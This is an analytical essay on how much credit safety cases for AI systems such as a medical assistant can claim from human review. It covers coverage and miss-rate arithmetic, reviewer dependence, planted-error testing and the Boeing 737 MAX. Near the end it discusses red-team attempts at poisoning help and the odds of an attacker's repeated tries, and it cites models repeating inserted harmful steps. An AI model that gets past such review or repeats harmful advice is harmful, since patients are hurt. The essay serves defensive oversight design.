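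A medical assistant that could recommend a fatal dose doesn't fit category 4, though a company might want to put it there because it only informs the doctor. Category 4 excludes software that requires a person to act to avoid harm, and the doctor would have to reject the dose to avoid a death. Category 3 covers information used for critical decisions, but it requires several independent safeguards, and the doctor is only one. The standard was written for military systems, so it fits medical assistants only loosely. Still, it offers little support for treating "a human makes the decision" as a reason for light testing.

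The same standard ranks safeguards by effectiveness. Removing the hazard by design comes first, followed in order by design changes that reduce the risk, engineered safety features, and warning devices. Procedures, training, signs and protective equipment come last, and developers should avoid relying on these alone where an accident could cause death or serious injury. An instruction to "review every answer before use" is a procedure, whereas a pharmacy system that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum is an engineered feature that works the same way however tired the staff are.

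### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a safety assessment gives people credit without testing them under realistic conditions. The aircraft had larger engines than its predecessor, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. A high reading from either of two sensors could activate it. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. A faulty reading had activated MCAS both times.

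Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS might activate by mistake. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, lists four assumptions that Boeing made about such failures:

- Pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counteract it with the normal flight controls, without a specific procedure.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
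- They would act immediately to reduce the increased forces on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, and Boeing used them for all its models. Because of them, Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". This classification determined how strict the requirements for the design, procedures and training were.

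Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator. It moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier controls and noticed the nose drop. But it didn't simulate the faulty sensor reading that could cause this movement. On the Lion Air and Ethiopian flights, that reading also made the captain's control column shake and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing's test therefore didn't show whether pilots could recognise the stabiliser problem among several others, as those crews had to.

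The faulty sensor both created the danger and made it harder for the pilots to respond. The LOPA rules are meant to exclude this kind of dependence, which could easily occur with an AI medical assistant. If the assistant misreads a patient's record, it may recommend the wrong drug, summarise the history wrongly and raise three irrelevant warnings. A trial that shows doctors the wrong drug with an accurate summary and no irrelevant warnings would repeat Boeing's mistake.

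The crews also reacted differently, so one crew's success was a poor guide to what the next would do. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on the flight just before the crash. That crew noticed the automatic movements after several had occurred, cut off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser and flew to their destination using manual trim. The next crew countered more than 20 automatic movements before losing control. The Ethiopian crew appear to have used the cutoff switches, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and the flight data suggest that the power was later back on.

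Warning pilots did not solve the problem either. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the symptoms and instructed pilots to use the cutoff switches and leave them off, but the Ethiopian crash still happened four months later.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to consider every alert that might accompany such a failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary to limit the harm if pilots did not react as assumed. It wanted the same for other airliners. It also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, to require their use in certification, and to set standards for systems that show crews which action matters most. In an NTSB press release, the chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed".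 The report did not assess whether the pilots were to blame. The recommendations don't depend on that, because if trained pilots can fail in this way, the design has to allow for it.

### Calculating what gets through

Let *c* be the coverage of dangerous outputs and *m* the miss rate. A dangerous output gets through if nobody examines it, which happens with probability 1 − *c*, or if somebody examines it and misses the problem, which happens with probability *cm*. Together these make

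1 − *c* + *cm* = 1 − *c*(1 − *m*).

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant produces a million treatment plans, of which 1,000 contain a dangerous error. Doctors examine 60% of the plans and miss 30% of the errors in them. (All the hospital's numbers here and below are invented.) If errors are equally common in the plans they skip, 400 get through unexamined. The doctors see the other 600, stop 420 and miss 180. A total of 580 get through, so the review reduces the number of errors by a factor of 1,000/580, or about 1.7.

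| Coverage | Miss rate | Errors that get through | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 580 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 0% | 400 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 30% | 300 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 10% | 190 | 5.3 |
| 100% | 10% | 100 | 10 |

At 60% coverage, even perfect doctors would reduce the risk by only a factor of 2.5. The hospital would gain more by having its existing doctors examine every plan. They might miss more errors because they had less time for each plan, but full coverage would still be better than their current 60% coverage if they missed fewer than 58% of the errors. A tenfold reduction requires at least 90% coverage, and at exactly 90% the doctors would have to catch every error in the plans they examined.

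The coverage in the formula is the share of *errors* examined, which can differ a lot from the share of plans. Doctors who open 60% of the plans might see 80% of the errors if they concentrate on complicated cases, and 440 errors would get through. If they skip long plans because they are busy, and most of the errors are in those, they might see only 40% of the errors, and 720 would get through. The hospital can't distinguish these cases from a log of opened plans alone, so it also needs to know where the errors are.

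### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose the hospital now has doctors examine every plan, and a second doctor reads whatever the first approves. The first still misses 300 errors. If the second doctor also misses 30%, independently of the first, 90 get through. More than 90 would probably get through in practice, because the second doctor sees only the errors that the first one missed, and the first doctor's signature makes those plans look safe.

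Nuclear engineers have long had formulas for this. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, developed a method for estimating human error that includes five levels of dependence between one task and the next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five formulas have the same form. If *m* is the miss rate without dependence and *d* the degree of dependence, the probability of a second failure after a first is

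*d* + (1 − *d*)*m*.

| Dependence | *d* | Second doctor's miss rate, if *m* = 30% | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 30% | 90 |
| Low | 1/20 | 33.5% | about 100 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 40% | 120 |
| High | 1/2 | 65% | 195 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 300 |

Under high dependence the formula becomes (1 + *m*)/2, and more than twice as many errors get through as under independence. The effect is far larger for good reviewers. If each doctor missed only 1% of errors, two independent doctors would let through one error in 10,000. Under high dependence, the second would miss 50.5% of the errors the first missed, so about one error in 200 would get through, compared with one in 100 for a single doctor.

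Analysts choose a level by judging how closely two tasks are related, for instance in time and place. The tasks are closely related when two doctors read the same plan on the same screen, one after the other. They are less so when the second reviewer is a pharmacist who works from the original prescription guidelines and cannot see the doctor's approval. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has since developed a model based on how the first failure changes the situation for the people who act next, which is a better criterion than whether they work in the same place.

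The values of *d* are much less certain than the fractions suggest. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park estimated *d* from students operating a simulated nuclear plant, and their eight published examples range from 20% to 100%. Each example is based on 12 to 16 trials with only one or two double failures. The examples are too few to replace the old values, and they may exaggerate dependence because they include no pair of tasks without a double failure.

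A hospital doesn't need to choose a dependence level if it measures double failures directly. Suppose it plants 100 errors, the first doctor misses 30, and the second then misses 18 of those. The second doctor's miss rate for errors the first doctor missed is 60%, and the safety case can use that figure directly. If the second doctor misses 30% when working alone, the formula gives a *d* of about 43%, close to high dependence.

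### How many planted errors a claim needs

A hospital that plants ten errors and sees its doctors catch all ten has not shown that they miss fewer than 10%. Doctors who miss 10% would catch all ten about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%). To support a claim at 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that doctors who miss at the claimed limit would pass it at most 5% of the time. With no misses allowed, the number of planted errors *n* must satisfy

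(1 − *m*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

For a limit of 10%, *n* is 29. For 1%, it is 299.

| Claim | Planted errors needed with no misses | Planted errors needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 30% | 9 | 14 |
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |

The same arithmetic applies when carmakers test whether drivers can control a fault. A European code of practice for driver assistance accepts 20 drivers without a failure as enough evidence for the "normally controllable" class. At 95% confidence, that result supports a success rate of at least about 86%, slightly below the 90% in the class's definition.

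Good reviewers can also fail such a test. Doctors who miss 5% of errors, well below the 10% limit, have only a 23% chance of catching all 29. Before testing begins, a hospital that expects a few misses should therefore plan a larger test and decide how many misses it will accept. If it simply repeats the 29-error test until the doctors pass, the stated confidence level no longer holds.

Most real tests will include misses, so the safety case should use the upper end of the plausible range for the miss rate. If doctors miss 30 of 100 planted errors, the best estimate is 30%, but at 95% confidence the result supports only a claim that they miss fewer than about 39%. With 60% coverage, using the higher figure raises the number of errors that get through from 580 to 634 per 1,000. In this case, the extra caution lowers the claimed reduction only slightly, from about 1.7-fold to 1.6-fold.

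The calculation treats each planted error as independent evidence about the whole group of reviewers. If three doctors see 100 errors each, the hospital learns a lot about those three and much less about its other doctors. The test must also use errors that are about as hard to spot as the assistant's own.

### When the credit is zero or negative

Without evidence of a miss rate, a safety case should claim no credit for human review. In the formula, this means setting *m* to 1, so that every error gets through regardless of coverage. Engineers who assess US military software similarly assume that it will fail unless someone has provided an analysis to support a lower figure. A hospital that finds an *m* of 1 too harsh on its conscientious doctors can plant a few dozen errors and replace the 1 with the share they miss.

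Even with more evidence, a safety case could not claim any credit for the poisoner or for a patient at home who receives a wrong dose. It also could not claim credit for a doctor who sees the plan only after a nurse has given the drug, however good the doctor is at finding mistakes.

Review can also make things worse, because reviewers sometimes change sound advice. At 60% coverage, the hospital's doctors examine about 599,400 sound plans and stop 420 errors. Suppose they alter 1% of the sound plans, and one in ten of those alterations introduces an error as dangerous as the ones they are looking for. They then create about 599 new errors. Adding the 580 errors they did not stop, about 1,179 dangerous plans reach patients, compared with 1,000 if there had been no review.

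The risk that review does more harm than good grows as the assistant improves. If one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, the doctors in this example do net harm when they spoil more than about seven sound plans in 10,000. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the limit falls to about seven in 100,000. A test that contains only planted errors can't show how often reviewers spoil sound plans, so trials need both sound and flawed cases, as in the study of default judgments.

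Credit can also turn negative if a company uses human review as a reason to remove another safeguard. Suppose the hospital has software that blocks 80% of dangerous doses. The hospital switches it off to avoid false alarms, reasoning that doctors now check the plans. Before the change, 200 of the 1,000 errors got through even without the doctors' help. Afterwards, 580 do. The safety case should compare the whole system before and after the change, because the doctors' own factor of 1.7 would be the same in both.

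### Why a tenfold reduction does little for catastrophes

A tenfold reduction in risk helps a great deal when harm is frequent and limited. It would save 900 of the hospital's patients from a dangerous error. For rare disasters, it is a small part of the reduction needed, because society tolerates them only at very low frequencies.

The fuel storage guidance gives an idea of the scale. For an accident that kills one person, it counts a frequency below one in 100,000 years as broadly acceptable. For one that kills between 11 and 50 people, the limit is one in ten million years. Suppose an AI system could contribute to an accident that kills 20 people, and without safeguards this would happen about once a century. To reach the broadly acceptable range, the safeguards together must reduce the frequency by a factor of 100,000. A tenfold reduction from human review is one of the five factors of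 ten required. (The guidance also tolerates higher frequencies if a company has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce them, but even the highest frequency in its table, one in 10,000 years, would require a factor of 100.)

Better reviewers can't easily make up the difference. To show that people miss fewer than one catastrophic output in 100,000, a developer would have to plant about 300,000 of them and have reviewers catch every one. Adding more reviewers doesn't help much if their failures are dependent. Many nuclear analysts set a minimum for the combined probability that several human actions fail, a practice that may have begun as a prompt to look for overlooked dependence. Looking for dependence is also useful when someone multiplies four reviewers' 10% failure rates to get one in 10,000, because that calculation assumes the reviewers fail independently.

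Repeated attempts make matters worse. If a reviewer misses 10% of harmful outputs and an attacker can try seven times, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%.

This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody locks the attacker out after catching one. Responding effectively to the first caught attempts, for example by suspending the account, may therefore reduce risk more than lowering the miss rate. For irreversible harms, most of the risk reduction has to come from other measures, such as limits on what the model can do or who can use it. Human review can still be worth having as one layer among several.

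### Whether the numbers are false precision

One could object that this arithmetic makes guesses look scientific, and the fields that supplied the rules offer good support for that objection. *MIL-STD-882E* describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine, so it uses categories. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry, which the NTSB cites, found that no methods existed for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular aircraft system. Engineers have used Swain and Guttmann's dependence values for decades, although nobody documented where they came from, and a number in a safety case can just as easily stay in use after the doubts of the people who chose it are forgotten.

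A safety case that leaves out the numbers still depends on them. Suppose it states only that doctors review every plan, so dangerous errors will rarely reach patients, and the hospital can tolerate at most 20 such errors. If there are 1,000 errors to begin with, the claim is true only if the doctors miss no more than 2% of them. The lowest miss rates in the published experiments were around a quarter, so the claim depends on an unstated miss rate less than a tenth of those.

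Rough estimates can still be useful. If the hospital knows only that coverage is between 50% and 70% and that doctors miss between 20% and 50% of the errors they see, then between 440 and 750 errors get through, a reduction by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3. That range is wide, but it rules out a tenfold reduction, and even the hospital's most optimistic estimates would not justify relying on the doctors alone.

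Boeing's assumption that pilots would act immediately had no number attached either. In its assessment, Boeing effectively treated the probability of an immediate response as close to 1, and its simulator tests did not include the conditions in which that probability turned out to be much lower. If Boeing had been required to state what share of crews would respond correctly within a few seconds, with the column shaking and the airspeed readings in conflict, someone would at least have had to ask what evidence supported the figure.

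## How to set up human review and keep its credit valid

A hospital can claim credit for its doctors' review only if it designs the review around the errors it must stop, tests it with planted errors, and repeats the test when conditions change. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, likewise treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need direct evaluation. The table lists six steps in order.

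| Step | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which outputs a person must review | Nobody examines some of the errors | A random sample of skipped outputs contains dangerous errors |
| Give the reviewer separate information and authority to refuse | Time to open the original records, and delays after a refusal | Doctors approve plans without opening the record, or managers reverse refusals |
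| Record the reviewer's judgment before showing the model's answer | The doctor does part of the model's work again | Recorded judgments become vague, or doctors abandon many correct ones |
| Limit the workload | More reviewers, or fewer outputs | Review times fall, or misses rise late in a shift |
| Plant known errors | Staff time, and a risk that a planted error reaches a patient | Doctors can tell planted errors from real ones |
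| Measure misses and wrong rejections | An expert's time to establish the right answers | More real errors reach patients than the measured rates predict |

### Choosing which outputs to review

Doctors should review every plan if they have time to do it properly. If they don't, the hospital needs a rule for choosing which plans to review, because people left to choose don't necessarily pick the riskiest outputs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops on overseeing an AI that graded students' tests. Most participants began by regrading every test. When they selected tests, some looked at extreme cases such as zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse, but one suggestion was to focus on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

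If reviewers check only the outputs that a second AI system flags, they will never see the errors it misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this problem for the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target error rate by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 reached it by reviewing other cases too. With perfect flagging, the numbers were 21 and 27. The gap exists because ordinary review can find errors the AI missed. That reason matters more than the exact numbers, which depend on assumed detection rates.

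For the medical assistant, a reasonable rule would be to review every plan that includes a drug whose helpful dose is close to its dangerous dose, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample takes little reviewer time and gives an estimate of how many dangerous errors are in the plans that nobody would otherwise review.

### Separate information and authority to refuse

The doctor needs the patient's original record, a dosing guide that the assistant didn't write, and instructions about what to compare. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced defects with no visible sign. Participants were often highly confident while missing these defects. They ran generic checks that could not reveal the problem, and some misread evidence of a defect when they had it. The instruction "Compare the dose with the patient's weight and kidney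 function in the record" is better than "check the plan", which invites the same kind of generic checking.

A clearer display doesn't necessarily help reviewers miss fewer errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The time saved is useful if reviewers spend it checking more outputs. But if a hospital got the same results and measured only its doctors' confidence, it would wrongly conclude that the interface had made them better at finding errors.

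Authority to refuse means a refusal stops the plan, even if the doctor has nothing better to propose. Someone else, such as a pharmacist, then has to take over the case. To check that refusing is a real option, the hospital can compare how long it takes to refuse a plan with how long it takes to approve one.

### A judgment before the model's answer

Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and deliberate pauses to make people think before they act. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested them with AI advice. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds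 or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for the forcing groups and 49% for people without any AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The forcing groups still chose the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time, while those who saw the suggestion immediately chose it 64% of the time. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay.

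Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer seems to lower average accuracy only slightly. In a randomised trial of diagnosis, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found 85% accuracy when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with traditional resources. With only 70 clinicians, the three-point gap between the two orders is small. Like other averages, these figures can't be used to work out a miss rate.

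The hospital should also keep the doctor's judgment from the assistant until the assistant has answered. Otherwise the assistant may repeat the doctor's error, and the doctor could mistake that for a second opinion. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave models 61 published medical cases along with a clinician's notes. When the notes left out the correct diagnosis, 14 of the 21 model configurations included it significantly less often than they did without notes. The researchers had also inserted harmful next steps into these notes. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the steps that experts had rated as potentially fatal.

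Hiding the doctor's notes altogether loses the benefit of good notes, which raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, though the models may have partly copied it from the notes. The hospital can keep most of this benefit by saving the assistant's independent answer first and then letting the doctor and the assistant exchange views.

### Prompts, reminders and hidden answers

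Many hospitals will want a remedy that takes less work than a separate diagnosis for every case. They could use a prompt that makes people reflect, but its effect seems to depend on the question. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to say what would happen if the plan's most important step failed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

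People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from people without a prompt. The assumptions group also gave the most accurate feedback before adjustment for differences between participants and tasks. After adjustment, its odds of being accurate were less than half those of the group without a prompt. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions prompt, which goes further than these results justify. Participants' preferences were also a poor guide, because they found the "what if" question more helpful.

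Reminding doctors that they are responsible is another easy measure, but it made almost no difference to accuracy in one experiment. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave 96 physicians ten written cases and showed them GPT-5.2's advice after they had recorded their own diagnosis. Physicians who read that they bore full responsibility were right in 59.6% of cases, compared with 59.2% in the control group. This counts against the idea that sole liability makes doctors check more carefully.

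A reminder that appeared only when the physician and the model disagreed worked better, with 71.7% of final diagnoses correct. But these physicians also agreed with the model and changed their diagnoses more often than the control group did, so the gain may have come from accepting good advice. The reminder also can't help when the physician and the model make the same mistake.

Accuracy ratings beside each answer raised scores in the June 2026 follow-up to the trial in Pakistan, which had 72 physicians. A hospital could copy this only if its ratings were reliably lower for wrong answers. If the assistant rates its own answers and gives a wrong one a high rating, doctors could become less careful.

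*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it is safer to hide AI predictions that are likely to be wrong. In the study, 259 clinicians decided how to treat patients with severe breathing problems, based on descriptions of the patients. The researchers already knew the right diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. When a prediction was hidden, clinicians read that the model deferred to them. The table covers only decisions where the prediction was one the researchers would hide.

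| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Treated when they shouldn't have | Failed to treat when they should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The mostly wrong predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment but left just as many patients without treatment they needed. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. A real system would also hide fewer of the wrong answers, because it couldn't reliably identify them.

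### A limit on workload

The hospital can limit how many plans a doctor reviews each day, based on how long a careful check takes. If a check takes six minutes and the doctor has two hours a day for it, the limit is 20 plans. If the assistant produces 50, the other 30 have to wait for another reviewer. If the doctor checked all 50 in those two hours, each plan would get less than two and a half minutes. The limit may make patients wait longer or require more staff.

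The audit of the Los Angeles court couldn't show whether short review times caused the misses, but a hospital can find out for its own doctors by comparing misses on busy and quiet days.

### Planting errors

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a protocol for such tests. An expert independently establishes the right answer, keeps a verified copy and introduces one known change. The protocol also compares how reviewers perform under neutral conditions and when explicitly told to look for errors. This matters because doctors who catch 90% of errors when told to look for them might catch 50% on an ordinary day, and a safety case should claim credit only for the lower figure.

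The planted errors should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems check the papers. Together the systems caught 93 errors, and all seven they missed were deletions. People may miss different errors from the ones AI misses, but doctors also find omissions hard to catch.

A hospital that plants errors in real work needs a reliable way to withdraw each one before anybody dispenses the drug, even if the doctor has approved it. Without that, the hospital should use invented patients. It should keep the errors rare and tell doctors that it plants them, but not when.

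### Counting sound advice that doctors reject

A doctor who rejects 70% of all plans at random will catch 70% of the errors. The hospital therefore also has to record what doctors do with sound plans, especially unusual ones, such as a high dose that is correct for a patient who has built up tolerance.

Doctors give good advice too little weight. In a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure, but AI assistance did not improve their average accuracy. Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI handle cases where it is confident and leaving the rest to clinicians. This might improve average accuracy, but a safety case could then claim no credit for human review of the AI's confident errors.

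Comparing reviewers with the AI alone can also show whether review helps at all. In a melanoma study reanalysed in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026), clinicians with AI support did about 8 percentage points better than clinicians alone, but about 2 points worse than the AI alone, or about 3 points worse when explanations were added. But on a coding benchmark in the same paper, people and AI together did better than either alone, passing 31% of tasks, compared with 19% for people and under 1% for the AI. The averages also don't show whether the melanoma clinicians stopped the most dangerous errors and introduced only minor ones, in which case review might still be worth keeping.

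### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Doctors who rely on AI for months may become worse at the work they are supposed to check. The best-known evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced AI that helps doctors find polyps. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all highly experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after.

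Critics have offered other explanations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou adds that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues described it as a source of hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions.

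A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after. These results are also statistically consistent with a fall to roughly 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. It tested doctors after the hospitals had removed the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary.

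The conditions in the Polish study are closer to those of a doctor who reviews an assistant's plans every day. Neither study measured how well doctors notice an AI's mistakes, but noticing a polyp that the AI has overlooked requires much the same skill as finding one without it. The evidence justifies checking for a decline in skill, but it is too weak to assume a decline of any particular size. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. They argue that doctors may simply be shifting their attention to other tasks, which becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails or misleads.

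### When to withdraw the credit

Credit for human review should end when the model is replaced, even if the new model scores about the same as the old one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. New instructions, or permission to write patient records, can change an assistant's errors as much as a new model can.

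Credit should also lapse when volume exceeds the tested workload or when reviewers start using AI to review. Litvak's best AI system caught 71 of the planted errors and the worst caught 30, so a doctor's choice of chatbot could make a large difference. The hospital can approve one tool and test doctors with it. If review times fall, doctors may be getting quicker with practice or may be skimming, so the hospital should suspend the credit until a new batch of planted errors shows which.

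A rise in missed planted errors is the most direct warning, but small monthly tests detect only large changes. Suppose doctors missed 40% of planted errors in the original test. The hospital now plants 20 a month and withdraws the credit if doctors miss 13 or more. If the miss rate is still 40%, a false alarm occurs in about 2% of months. The test detects a rise to 70% in 77% of months, but a rise to 55% in only 25%. The hospital should therefore also add up the results over several months.

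The hospital must decide in advance what it will do if credit is withdrawn. If the system is not safe enough without the credit, the hospital must restrict the assistant or switch it off until a new test succeeds. Someone who doesn't depend on the assistant to meet their targets should make that decision.

### Rewriting the doctor's claim

Consider the claim "a doctor reviews all advice, so errors will not reach patients". It doesn't specify which errors it means, it assumes complete coverage, and it implies a miss rate of zero. With invented test results, a hospital could replace it with this:

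> On this hospital's adult wards, when version 3 of the assistant recommends at least ten times the correct dose, review by a ward doctor stops at least half of these errors before the patient receives the drug.

In this setting, each doctor reviews at most 20 plans a day and can check the original record and a separate dosing guide. To test the review, a pharmacist planted 100 tenfold overdoses in the ordinary work of 50 doctors. The doctors never opened 10 of these plans and approved another 30, so 40 errors got past them. At 95% confidence, this result supports a claim that fewer than about 49% of such errors get past, so the safety case can claim that the doctors catch "at least half".

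The pharmacist also followed 6,000 sound plans and found none that a doctor had made dangerous. This supports the claim that doctors make fewer than one in 2,000 sound plans dangerous. If one plan in 1,000 contains a tenfold overdose, the review stops at least one overdose per 2,000 plans, so it prevents more dangerous errors than it creates.

The safety case lists these defeaters and the hospital's answers:

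- The planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The pharmacist copied them from overdoses that version 3 had recommended during testing.
- Doctors may be more careful because they know about the tests. They didn't know when the tests would happen, and the hospital accepts the remaining doubt.
- More real overdoses may reach patients than the claim predicts. The pharmacist compares the claim with incident records every month.
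- Doctors may miss smaller overdoses and omitted warnings more often. The hospital claims no credit for those.

The credit expires after 12 months, or earlier if any of the following happens:

- The hospital changes the model, its instructions or its access to records.
- Doctors receive more than 20 plans a day.
- Doctors start checking plans with another AI system.
- At least 13 of a month's 20 planted errors get past the doctors.
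- The median review time falls below four minutes, from six in the original test.

The new claim is much weaker than the old one. Under it, up to 500 out of 1,000 tenfold overdoses could get past the doctors, so the hospital still needs another safeguard, such as pharmacy software that blocks doses above a fixed maximum.

### What replaces it for the patient and the poisoner

For a patient at home, the safety case has to rely on limits on what the assistant can tell the patient. The company could restrict the assistant to giving the public doses copied from approved leaflets, with separate software that blocks any other number. The safety case would then claim that every dose that reaches a patient matches the leaflet for that drug. Engineers can test this, but they would also have to test whether the assistant picks the right drug and leaflet when patients describe their problem in their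 own words. If the company wants credit for human review, it can have a pharmacist approve answers before patients see them and measure how many errors the pharmacist misses.

For the poisoner, the safety case needs claims about access, refusals and how much the assistant adds to what the person could already find out. Suppose hired testers pose as nurses and make 300 varied attempts to get help with a poisoning, and none succeeds. At 95% confidence, this supports a success rate below about 1% per attempt for people with similar skills. An attacker with 50 tries could still have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company suspends an account after three refused attempts, that chance falls to about 3%, as long as the attacker can't simply open another account. The company therefore needs evidence that it verifies its users' identities.

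A safety case can still claim credit for human review against the poisoner if the reviewers are employees who check suspicious conversations. The company would have to measure how many dangerous conversations reach the reviewers, how many of those they recognise, and how quickly they can suspend an account or call the police.
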